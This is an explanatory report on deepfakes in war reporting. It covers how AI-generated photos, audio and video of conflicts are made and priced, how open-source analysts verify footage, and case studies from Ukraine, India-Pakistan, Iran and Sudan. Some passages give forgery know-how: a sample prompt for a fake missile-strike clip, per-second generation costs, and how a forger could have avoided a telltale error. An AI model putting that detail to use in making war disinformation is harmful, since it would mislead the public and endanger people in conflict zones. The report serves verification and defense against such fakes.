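# Deepfakes in War Reporting: Fabricated Photos, Audio and Video, and the Cost of Proving What Is Real

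## How war footage is faked, how it is checked, and what each costs

A deepfake is a photo, recording or video generated or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it appears to show something that did not happen. The word comes from pornography and spread after a Reddit user posted a tool for putting celebrities' faces into sex videos. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) widened it to cover any highly realistic digital forgery of images, video or sound.

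False pictures of war are much older than AI, and until recently most of those online were real pictures with false captions. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) date the shift to AI fakes to the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Both work at WITNESS, which helps people use video to document human rights abuses. They write that earlier wars in Armenia, Ukraine and Gaza had produced many recycled images, fake live streams and video-game clips, but far less AI-generated material. More AI fakes followed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* describes fabricated drone footage, satellite images and statements from that war, many of which reached millions of viewers.

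### Five kinds of misleading footage

A fully generated picture or clip shows nothing that a camera recorded. In March 2026, X users shared images that supposedly showed American soldiers captured by Iran. Some still had the logo of Google's AI model Gemini in the bottom right corner, Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*.

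To make a lip-sync deepfake, a forger takes real footage of a person and changes the mouth and voice. Researchers at the University of Washington made an early example, a video in which Barack Obama appeared to say things he had never said. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Chesney and Citron cite the startup Lyrebird, which posted short clips in which Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton seemed to admire its product. Audio alone is hard to check because it has no buildings or shadows to compare with a map.

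AI can also alter a real original. On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of its gates blowing apart. According to Alimardani and Gregory, forensic analysis suggests that someone probably made the clip with AI from still photographs in a 2021 article. This kind of fake is hard to discredit because the prison and the attack were both real.

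Miscaptioning footage requires no AI. One video that X users linked to the Iran war showed a chemical warehouse exploding in Tianjin, China, in 2015. A photo said to show fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah capturing Israeli towns was a Reuters picture of a military exercise in May 2023. Software that looks for traces of AI will find none in either, since both are authentic.

### From a prompt to a clip

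To generate a clip, a person types a description, such as "phone video from a balcony at dusk, a missile hits an apartment block, people shout". Most recent video generators use a method called diffusion. Developers add random noise, like the static on an old television, to huge numbers of captioned videos and train a neural network to predict that noise so that software can subtract it. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise for all the frames and removes a little at a time over many steps, using a numerical version of the prompt to steer each step towards pictures that fit the words. Because the network processes the frames together, a wall that appears in the first second will usually still be there in the fifth. A decoder turns the result into ordinary video, and newer models add matching sound. The clip shows what a strike typically looks like, not a particular street,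 so shop signs can be gibberish and the buildings may not match any map.

A forger can also give a video generator real pictures to work from, and a single press photograph of a real building is enough to start. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November 2026, accepts up to six reference images and can fill in the seconds between a first and a last frame that the user supplies.

Google bills for this model in tokens, small units of output. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives the rates from Google's own pages: $12 per million tokens, and 5,792 tokens for each second of video at 720p, a modest high-definition resolution. The sum is short:

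5,792 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.07 per second, or about $0.70 for ten seconds.

The same ten seconds cost $2.09 at 4K, the sharpest setting, and 23 cents at 360p. A clip meant to look like a shaky phone video forwarded many times hardly needs more than 360p. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that free users of Google Vids, the company's video editor, can make 15-second clips at no extra cost.

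Until September 2025, Google charged $0.75 a second for video with sound from Veo 3, then its main video model, according to The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 916 video and drops prices by half* (2025). A ten-second clip cost $7.50, so the price of a usable clip from Google fell by about nine-tenths in fourteen months. Google still listed a more expensive model, standard Veo 3.1, at $0.40 a second in August 2026, but a forger needs only the cheapest model that will fool people on a phone screen.

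Faking footage also takes less work than it used to. When a New York Times reporter tried an early face-swapping program, he used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to get a semi-realistic result, and he needed an experienced helper to make a convincing one.

### Checking one strike video

Suppose someone posts a ten-second clip on X at noon and writes in the caption that a missile has just hit an apartment block in a city that has been under attack for a week. Journalists and human rights investigators would check it through open-source investigation (often called OSINT), which means establishing facts from public material such as posts, maps and satellite images.

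Analysts look first for the earliest upload, because the copy that goes viral is often a repost without its original caption and date. They search several platforms in the local language, sort the results by time, and then examine the account. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia found that professional fact-checkers consider how old an account is, how often it posts and whether it is open about using AI. None of this is conclusive, and one suspect item they examined came from a verified account about five years old. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst in Israel, told Tuquero that some accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis.

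The analyst next runs a reverse image search, putting still frames from the clip through Google or TinEye to look for copies older than the supposed strike. For the Tianjin video, this turns up older copies within minutes. An empty result proves little, since a new fake and a new authentic clip would both have no earlier copies to find.

Geolocation means finding where the camera stood. The analyst lists fixed features, such as a minaret, a bend in the road or an unusual row of balconies, and looks for the same arrangement on satellite images and street-level photos. Several features have to line up from a single viewpoint. A fully generated street usually won't match any real place, but a clip built from a photograph of a real place can pass this check.

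Once analysts know the place, they can use shadows to help work out the date. The height of a post divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a six-metre lamp post with a six-metre shadow means the sun is at 45 degrees. With the compass direction of the shadow, the analyst can work out the time of day and two possible dates in the year, one on each side of the solstice. Shadows cannot give the year, so the analyst compares satellite images. If the block is intact in Monday's image and in ruins in Wednesday's, the strike happened in between. Weather records can also rule out days, such as those without rain when the street in the clip is wet.

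A missile strike in a city has many witnesses, so the analyst looks for footage from a second angle. Tuquero applies this test to a video that supposedly showed Iran sinking the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, noting that people near a real sinking would have seen it and some might have filmed it. The analyst also asks the person who posted the clip for the original file, any footage from just before and after, and where they stood. The original file is useful because platforms often strip out its camera data.

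Last, the analyst looks for signs of AI. The lines on the deck of the "sunken" carrier did not match photographs of the real ship. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* describes a picture of a rifle with a barrel at each end. Other clues are odd lighting, distorted lettering and suspiciously quiet backgrounds. Gemini can also check an image for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google puts into its generated media. The watermark is strong evidence of AI, but an image without it may still be AI-generated, because other tools may not add it. Analysts can also use detectors, programs that estimate from a file's contents whether AI made or altered it, but their reliability is uneven.

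These clues go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Tuquero advised readers to be wary of clips of eight seconds or less, which was reasonable because generators such as Veo made nothing longer. By November Google's newer model could generate 15 seconds at once and up to 30 with extensions. Henk van Ess, who wrote a guide to detecting AI content for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), warns that a journalist trained on 2023 methods may pass an obvious fake as authentic. He considers such false confidence more dangerous than doubt.

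Sinar Project's *Reporter's Guide to Detecting AI-Generated Content* summarises Van Ess's three levels of checking: 30 seconds for breaking news, five minutes for a standard story, and a deep investigation when the stakes are high. Van Ess says traditional fact-checking takes "hours or days". The times below are assumptions about how long each part of a deep investigation takes one experienced analyst with a moderately difficult clip.

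| Step | What would end the check early | Assumed working time |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest upload | A post older than the strike | 20–60 minutes |
| Reverse image search | An older copy under another caption | 10–20 minutes |
| Geolocation | A different city, or no real place | 1–4 hours |
| Dating | Shadows, weather or satellite images that contradict the caption | 30 minutes–2 hours |
| Second angle | Other footage showing the block intact | 30 minutes–2 hours |
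| Contact with the source | An admission, or an original file with the wrong date | 30–60 minutes, plus the wait for a reply |
| Signs of AI | A watermark or an impossible object | 20–40 minutes |
| **Total** | | **3 hours 20 minutes–11 hours** |

If an analyst's hour costs $40, also an assumption, the full check costs between $133 and $440, or roughly 190 to 630 times the price of the clip. That comparison leaves out the forger's time and repeated attempts. If the forger works for half an hour at the same rate and makes ten attempts at 70 cents each, the fake costs $27 and the check costs about 5 to 16 times as much. Several newsrooms may also each pay to check the same clip.

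The total also doesn't show that real footage is often the most expensive to check. An analyst can stop as soon as one solid contradiction exposes a fake, but has to complete every step to confirm that a clip is authentic.

### Two ways to be wrong

Even a thorough check can end without an answer. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a recording of a security-camera screen that appeared to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike and its civilian victims were real. Some tools and experts in the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of analysts that WITNESS runs, found evidence of AI in the video. But BBC Verify and the forensic specialist Hany Farid found no conclusive sign of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory call the case unresolved.

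An editor who demands more proof of such a clip is less likely to believe a fake but more likely to reject something real. A newsroom that waits for every step in the table will seldom broadcast a forgery, but it will also leave genuine attacks unreported for hours or days. Chesney and Citron predicted that news organisations might hold back from reporting real, disturbing events quickly for fear that the evidence would turn out to be fake. Members of the public also reject real images, and they do less checking first. When The New York Times published a photojournalist's picture of huge crowds in Tehran after Iran named its new supreme leader, an X account wrongly declared it AI-generated.

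Some people benefit from that kind of doubt. In a paper posted in July 2018 and published in the California Law Review in 2019, Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, which becomes easier once everybody knows that convincing fakes exist. Simply denying a recording takes no technology, but they also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused person produces a deepfake that seems to contradict the real recording. They argued that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers", so each warning about deepfakes also helps someone who wants to disown an authentic video.

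The term implies a liar, but many people who call a real photograph fake sincerely believe that it is. Their accusations burden everyone else about as much as a liar's do. Persuasively rebutting a one-sentence accusation may take all the hours listed in the table.

### What war adds to the bill

War slows nearly every step of checking footage. By 18 June 2025 Iran had imposed a near-total internet blackout on much of the country, and a man in Tehran who had been in touch with WITNESS answered its messages only after some connections returned on 21 June. During a blackout, other witnesses cannot upload footage from a second angle, and the person who filmed a clip cannot send the original file. Bombing keeps reporters away from the site. Contact can also endanger the source, since a government that punishes dissent may want to know who filmed what.

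The parties also control what outsiders can compare a clip with. Iranian state news, almost the only source during the blackout, played down the destruction. Alimardani and Gregory write that when people got back online, they met Israeli messaging that was only about precision strikes. In the 2026 war, commercial satellite companies restricted their images of the region, removing much of the before-and-after evidence. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that the restrictions "significantly delayed" verification.

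Audiences want pictures within minutes. A 30-second check may catch a leftover logo or a rifle with two barrels, but it cannot place a building on a map. Sam Dubberley, who directs digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, said that his team spots obvious fakes quickly and that AI has not changed how it examines possible war crimes. The volume of false material still slows the team down, because it has more to sort through and a more doubtful public to convince. Investigators who preserve footage for future trials now have to show whether anyone synthesised or manipulated it, as well as where and when it was recorded.

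## The Zelensky surrender video of 2022 and later fabricated statements

Unlike a fabricated explosion, a fabricated statement has a supposed speaker who can deny it. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine did so on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, after hackers published a deepfake in which he appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. Later forgers chose statements that a denial could not settle and used invented speakers.

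### The video and the reply

The hackers used news outlets that Ukrainians already knew. They put the video on the website of Segodnya, a Russian-language Ukrainian tabloid, and ran a matching message along the bottom of the screen on the television channel Ukraine 24. According to *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, the text urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and falsely stated that Zelensky had fled Kyiv. Accounts differ on whether the video itself also aired. The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president* cites a statement that it did, while Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) describes only a written summary.

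A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted the file the same day. The file's metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload, though that may only be when somebody saved the final copy.

The video ran for about a minute. It opened with "Dear Ukrainians! Dear defenders!", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes down deep fake video of Ukrainian president* (2022). The figure at the podium then said that being president had not been easy and that people should go home to their families. The lips matched the words passably, but The Verge noted that the head was too large for the body and more pixelated, and that the voice was much deeper than Zelensky's. Viewers also noticed that the accent was wrong.

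On 2 March, two weeks before the surrender video appeared, the Ukrainian government's Center for Strategic Communications warned that Russia might use a deepfake to fake a surrender. It told soldiers and civilians to pause if they saw Zelensky announce one. Ukraine's military intelligence agency also released a video that month about how states could use deepfakes to spread panic.

Zelensky answered on the day of the hack with a short video on his Telegram channel. He called the messages a childish provocation and said "we don't plan to lay down any arms", according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). Meta removed the deepfake from Facebook and its other platforms and alerted rival companies. YouTube and Twitter also took it down, although Twitter allowed copies that users posted to expose it as a fake. Users of VKontakte, the Russian social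 network, kept spreading the surrender message. Some Russian commenters guessed that Zelensky had released the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", and much of the press blamed the Russian government. Moscow never claimed responsibility, and by late 2023 nobody had published significant evidence that it was involved.

### Why it failed

John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, said in Fortune (2022), "The deepfake wasn't convincing, and he [Zelensky] could reply fast." Sam Gregory of WITNESS thought the government's warning had also helped to slow the video's spread in the West.

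Zelensky's denial was more effective than most because an order to surrender counts only as long as the president stands by it. By disowning the video, he both exposed the fake and cancelled the order, and nobody had to analyze the footage. But this worked only because he was free, had a working connection and could reach a large audience through a channel people knew to be his. If he had been out of contact for a day, soldiers would have had to judge the video by its quality and its source. Since the source was a real Ukrainian news site, the usual advice to check where a video comes from would have misled them.

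No one can tell from this one case which condition mattered most, because all of them held at once. A well-made version might also have failed, given the warning and the quick reply. Gregory was less confident about other countries, where the target of a fake may not be able to challenge it as directly.

A deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing peace circulated the same month, but it was even less of a test of whether such videos could deceive people. Its maker altered the mouth in a real address that the Kremlin had posted on 21 February, according to Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender*. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian who shared it on Twitter, admitted in his next tweet that it was fake and called it better made than the Zelensky video.

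### Warnings and the doubt that came with them

Ukraine's warning seems to have helped, but warnings can also make people doubt real footage. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, published in the journal PLOS ONE, looked for such doubt on Twitter. They searched for tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin", and collected 4,869. They then removed bare links to news stories or pictures, duplicates, tweets in languages other than English, German and French, and tweets with too little text to interpret:

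4,869 − 1,984 − 212 − 590 − 691 − 161 = 1,231 tweets.

The researchers analysed these tweets by theme. One of them did most of the analysis, labelling what each tweet expressed and sorting the labels into broader groups, and regularly discussed the results with the others.

In 36 tweets, people treated the Zelensky deepfake as expected, which suggests that the warnings had reached them. But 60 tweets labelled real media as fake, while 11 correctly identified a deepfake and 25 pointed out signs that a video was not one. A popular example of supposed fakery was a video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A flaw in the video file caused this, but users concluded that he was gravely ill or in hiding and that a deepfake had taken his place. Across the sample, 155 tweets contained theories about deepfaked world leaders, and 21 called the entire war a deepfake.

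The Ukrainian government added to the problem by releasing a computer-generated film of Paris under bombardment, meant to make Europeans imagine the war at home. In 15 tweets, users responded with distrust of other material from Ukraine, reasoning that a government that could make such a film could also fabricate its evidence. Twomey and colleagues advise bodies that depend on public trust not to use deepfakes, even openly labelled ones, in their own messages.

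Officials also used the word "deepfake" too loosely. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna reported video calls with a deepfake of Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility but did not explain their method. The researchers think it more likely that the pair reused clips from an old interview or altered the lip movements.

People who believed the Zelensky video had no reason to write "deepfake", so the search could not find them. The figures of 60 and 11 therefore do not show that people doubted real videos more often than they fell for fakes. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they left out tweets in Russian and Ukrainian and could not identify accounts that spread doubt deliberately. They also had no comparison group of people who had heard no warnings. The tweets show that talk of deepfakes and distrust of real footage went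 together, but only experiments can show how far one caused the other.

The warning of 2 March covered only one man and one message, so people could still believe other footage, such as a video of a burning street. A general reminder that any war footage may be fake gives people nothing specific to look for and a reason to doubt everything. It probably protects them less and does more damage, although the study did not compare the two kinds of warning.

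### Two jets in May 2025

On 8 May 2025, during a brief conflict between India and Pakistan, a video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appeared to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India* transcribed the key line as "We regret to confirm that two JF-17 aircraft were lost during active duty."

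The clip was a lip-sync deepfake. Chatterjee (2025) reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, that its maker had put a synthetic voice over real footage of Chaudhry at a press conference and that his lips did not match the words. Alt News, another Indian site, found several such mismatches in the full version, which lasts one minute and 37 seconds.

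NewsMeter's *Fact Check* traced the footage to an old press conference, while *FACT CHECK*, from the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, linked it to one that Chaudhry had held that Thursday. In both accounts, the press conference was real. NewsMeter also ran the audio through Deepfake-o-Meter, a website that offers several detectors, and five of the seven audio classifiers rated it synthetic with high confidence. The Pakistani site Soch Fact Check, which had received the clip over WhatsApp, got the same result with a different tool. The general also oddly uses "Operation Sindoor", India's name for its own campaign, as if it were a neutral label.

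The fake got further into the press than the Zelensky video had. The Times of India reported on it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and Alt News found that news outlets had published stories based on it and then deleted them. Editors had less reason to be suspicious because the clip was better made, and losing two aircraft during an air battle is far more plausible than a sudden national surrender. The Indian broadcaster NDTV had also reported that day, citing unnamed sources, that an Indian missile had brought down a Pakistani F-16.

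Pakistan's information minister, Attaullah Tarar, dismissed the Indian claims of downed jets as "fake and concocted stories". Zelensky's denial had settled the matter because surrender was his own decision, but Tarar's settled very little because a government at war has reason to deny losing aircraft whether or not it has lost any. Readers had to rely on people who had examined the lips and voice in the video. Their findings showed that Chaudhry had not made the statement, but not how many jets Pakistan had lost.

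Forgers soon used the method against India. In July 2025 a video spread in which General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff, seemed to say that his side had lost seven jets in the May fighting. *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan* (Chowdhury, 2025) found that somebody had inserted an AI-generated passage into a real speech Chauhan had recently given in New Delhi. Dawn checked a similar clip, a supposed Indian admission that four Rafale fighters had been lost. One post of it on X had gained 59,600 views. A forensic tool detected possible manipulation only from about 27 seconds in, so anyone who checked just the opening and recognised the speech would have found nothing wrong.

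### Soldiers who do not exist

In early November 2025, while Russian forces were fighting for the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, a fabricated video began to spread that showed an unnamed soldier instead of a public figure. A young man in Ukrainian uniform weeps in the back of a military vehicle. He says in Russian that he is only 23, has been mobilised and is on his way to the front at Chasiv Yar. Ukraine's army could hardly produce him to deny the story, and it could not easily prove that no such conscript existed.

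The clip was on Facebook by 3 November. Within days, X users had posted it in at least 13 languages. Most of the posts examined by Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, had no Community Note, a correction that X attaches once volunteers of differing views rate it helpful. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake*, found the clip especially widespread in Germany and Hungary. One Hungarian account's post reached at least 1.8 million views.

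DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the video to @fantomoko, a TikTok account that has since been deleted. The account had published dozens of similar clips, some still marked with the logo of Sora, the OpenAI video generator whose second version had come out on 30 September. The soldier's helmet did not match Ukrainian army equipment. A facial recognition search led to Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian streamer known as Kussia88, and other clips used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Putin who lives in New York. Gubanov told DW that he had "absolutely no connection" to the clips. His denial helped fact-checkers, but a viewer in Hungary who had never heard of him saw an unknown soldier and had no reason to look for a denial.

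Ukraine does not conscript men under 25, which directly contradicts the story. The forger could easily have avoided this mistake. Specifying a 26-year-old soldier in the prompt would have removed the most persuasive objection for an ordinary reader.

Other clips showed groups surrendering. A post on X on 5 November claimed that thousands of Ukrainians were surrendering in Pokrovsk, but Malashenko (2025) noted in *Fact Check* that the accompanying videos carried an AI tool's watermark. Ukraine denied any mass surrender. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reports that the news agency AFP counted dozens of such videos, which drew millions of views before the platforms intervened. NBC News reviewed 21 and found the Sora logo on at least half. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian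 Soldiers* found that some Facebook users believed footage was real even when it carried a visible logo.

Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, blames Russia in its headline. The clips suited Russian aims, but Scroll.media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*, which summarizes NBC's investigation, attributes them to unknown actors. Some makers of such videos may just want an audience. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, April 2026) describes invented American soldiers in the same miserable conditions, including one in a snowfield who asks whether she has earned "your follow and your thumbs up yet".

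At least nine fact-checking organisations and newsrooms examined the video of the crying 23-year-old, but it reappeared on 27 August 2026. An X account called @EyeOfGermany posted it with a German text saying that rich Ukrainians buy their way out of the draft while recruiters push the poor into vans. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, examined this version, which included a second weeping soldier. A detector rated the first man 99% likely to be AI-generated and the second 92%. Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) followed a month later. Reporters can investigate bribery and forced recruitment with real evidence. A fake conscript settles nothing about either, but gives anyone who wants to dismiss the subject an easy excuse.

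### Lawmakers and other officials

Forgers still impersonate real people, although many now choose less famous ones. In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that the clips collected about 130,000 views in two weeks, as the website gen-ai.news (2026) reported in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*. That is about a fourteenth of the views that a single Hungarian post of the crying soldier drew, though platforms count views differently.

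A lawmaker can deny a fabricated statement, but far fewer people follow a lawmaker's Telegram channel than the president's. One member of parliament cannot surrender on a country's behalf, so a fake clip of a lawmaker can only suggest that the political class is becoming discouraged. A viewer may keep that impression after forgetting who supposedly spoke.

Other fakes tried to exploit specific disputes. In a July 2026 video, Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, appeared to say that Ukraine "doesn't need help from Poland". Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Russia spread AI-generated deepfake video aimed at sowing Poland-Ukraine discord* (2026) reported that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, blamed Russia. In another fake, the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Stefanchuk, appeared to promise heating only to families with men in the armed forces.

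### The bridge that fell a day later

AI footage has also spread pro-Ukrainian claims. On 16 November 2026, after drones attacked the Kerch bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea, the Instagram account @suetanews posted AI footage of the damage. The Ukrainian caption described a road broken in at least two places and a bent arch over the shipping channel. Russian officials could have denied the damage, but they would also have had reason to deny it if it were real.

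Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found Google's SynthID watermark in the video, and the detector Hive rated it 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The railway bridge beside the road had the wrong structure and looked as if it carried cars, and the damage changed from one shot to the next. The fact-checkers searched for news reports showing the same destruction and found none.

That last piece of evidence was out of date by the next day. A second wave of attacks hit the bridge before morning, and on 17 November news reports appeared to show that the arches and deck of the road bridge had collapsed completely. Lead Stories added the news to its article and correctly kept its verdict, because the watermark and the misdrawn railway were still evidence of fabrication. But a reader who had seen only the 16 November headline, with the word "fake" in capitals, had a new reason to disbelieve the real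 pictures the next day.

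## Cloned voices and a disowned recording in Sudan's war

In Sudan, the best-known fabricated statements were sound recordings. The war began on 15 April 2023 between the Sudanese Armed Forces, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, better known as Hemedti. The fighting soon silenced most of the press that could have checked such recordings. *Sudan Wartime Online Propaganda* (el Obeid, 2026) reports that 26 newspapers, 17 radio stations and six television stations had shut down by November 2023. At least 431 journalists have fled the country. Only 28.7% of Sudanese have internet access, so many people hear about a recording secondhand and never see the correction.

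### Why a voice is hard to check

A recording of a private phone call has no scene to match with a map and rarely has a second witness. *ArFake* (Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent systems can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Politicians leave hours of it online. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* reports that WITNESS's rapid response force investigated six high-impact cases in depth during its pilot project, four of them audio.

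Analysts have to work with the sound itself, but phone networks and messaging apps compress it, discarding detail that listeners hardly miss and a detector may need. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes severe drops in detection on recordings that still sound good. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) adds that the problem recurs with detectors trained on clean audio.

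In a 2026 contest in detecting fake Arabic speech, the organisers' standard detector had an equal error rate of 14.54% on unfamiliar dialects and 27.11% on recordings with noise, echo or compression. At an equal error rate, the share of fakes the detector misses is the same as the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026), in *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*, cut the two rates to 1.96% and 1.04%. Much of the improvement on poor recordings came from adding noise and distortion to the training clips, which reduced one detector's error rate on those recordings from 17.32% to 1.83%.

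So detectors can work on bad audio if their developers anticipate what kind it will be. In one Sudanese case, a leaked walkie-talkie transmission allegedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. The detectors failed on it because their developers had not included walkie-talkie sound in the training data, according to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025). The analysts reported low confidence rather than guess.

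Dialect causes further errors. Elsetohy and colleagues trained a detector on seven Arabic dialects, tested it on an eighth, and repeated this for each dialect. Accuracy on the dialect left out of training ranged from 88.45% to 93.51%. None of the eight dialects was Sudanese. Human experts can sometimes catch a tool's mistakes, but Wojciak and anlen (2025) write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that experts who did not know the local language had to rely on the tools alone.

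Even a correct finding that a recording is not AI-generated does not establish who is speaking, since a recording of a human impersonator would get the same result. To identify the speaker, analysts compare the recording with authentic samples of the person's voice, which are much easier to find for a president than for a local commander.

### Fabricated recordings

In late August 2023 a TikTok account called The Voice of Sudan began posting supposedly leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the president whom the army overthrew in 2019. In them he seemed to criticise the country's current military leaders. Al-Bashir had not appeared in public for a year and was reportedly seriously ill, which would have made it difficult for him to deny the recordings. They drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to The Decoder's *AI voice clone of ex president reaches hundreds of thousands*. TikTok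 removed the account after the BBC exposed the voice as a clone in October. The Georgetown Security Studies Review calls the motive unclear.

The forger had apparently reused a Sudanese commentator's livestreams, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1089* (2025). This suggests voice conversion, which keeps one person's words, rhythm and accent but makes the voice sound like someone else's. Mohamed Sabry, a Sudanese AI researcher, said in 2024 that voice clones in Sudanese dialects sounded robotic even to inexperienced listeners, according to African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*. Voice conversion would have avoided this problem because the dialect comes from a real Sudanese speaker. The method also leaves evidence, since anyone who finds the original livestream can compare it with the fake.

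In mid-March 2024 the broadcaster Jonny Gould posted a recording on X in which al-Burhan appeared to order his troops to kill civilians, deploy snipers and occupy buildings. It gained 230,000 views, and well-known Sudanese politicians shared it. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that the recording was AI-generated, according to Mohamed (2025) in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of how people reacted to such material. A denial from al-Burhan would have done little to settle whether the recording was real, just as Pakistan's denial did little to settle whether it had lost jets.

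Another recording from that month began as satire. Obai Alsadig used AI to fake a recording of a secret meeting at which Hemedti and leaders of the Forces of Freedom and Change, a civilian coalition, discussed a plan for a coup. Alsadig told African Arguments that it was "sarcastic with weak dialogue and fake" and that he wanted to show how easily people could make such things. Journalists and army-aligned national television shared it as real before it was taken down. The recording suited the army, whose supporters describe the war as a coup that the RSF had planned in advance. An audio file can't display a logo, so a disclaimer that appears only in the caption is lost when someone forwards the file without the caption.

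Some fabricated audio doesn't imitate a famous speaker. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) describes anonymous warnings in WhatsApp groups that huge rebel convoys were approaching. The warnings came with fabricated clips of women crying for help or of simulated explosions. Rights organisations told the newspaper that such rumours had driven people out of areas that had seen no fighting. Voice comparison can't help verify an unknown woman's scream, and a forger could record one on a phone without any AI.

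AI accounts for only a small part of the false material in Sudan. Mohamed found that most of it was false text or real media taken out of context. In October 2025, for example, Algeria's representative to the United Nations cited a photo of a public hanging as evidence of RSF abuses. Beam Reports traced the photo to Chad, according to AFP's *Sudan's parallel war on social media* (2025).

### Ardol's denial

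Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, tried to use public awareness of voice cloning to defend himself. In the summer of 2023 somebody leaked a recording of him talking with two other political figures, Nour al-Daem Taha and Abdelwahab Jameel. African Arguments reports that Ardol mocked the army's leader and seemed willing to accept any offer from the RSF. In mid-July he posted a "joint public statement" with Taha on X, blaming AI. He argued that samples of their voices were freely available and that opponents had used them to make the recording.

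Mohamed concludes that the recording was authentic, citing the African Arguments article and public investigations. The article treats the denial as an example of the liar's dividend but includes no forensic analysis of the recording. It also dates the denial to June.

### What the commenters objected to

Mohamed compared the replies to Gould's post with the replies to Ardol's. Mohamed had planned to cover more posts, including some about Hemedti's supposed death, but dropped those because the first one was hard to trace, and dropped another because it shared a recording already labelled a deepfake. For the remaining two, Mohamed collected the most-liked text comments, removed those with profanity, and sorted the rest by whether the commenter trusted the post, distrusted it, treated its truth as unimportant, or gave little indication either way. Mohamed then gave each distrustful comment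 one to three labels for its themes, and went through the labelling three times to make it consistent.

| | Gould's post of the fake al-Burhan recording | Ardol's denial of the real recording |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Most common theme in the distrust | Distrust of the source (37%) | Disbelief that AI was involved (35.2%) |

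Most commenters rejected both false posts, but their reasons for rejecting Gould's had little to do with the sound. Some accused him of taking money from the RSF or the United Arab Emirates, or of spreading Israeli propaganda. Others declared their support for the army or corrected his caption, which called al-Burhan the head of the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan. Only 10.3% of the theme labels concerned AI. Mohamed concludes that people relied on the source and their own political loyalties more than on technical signs, and that their apparent resistance gives "a misleading sense of safety". Someone who judges a recording by who posted it may also reject a real one.

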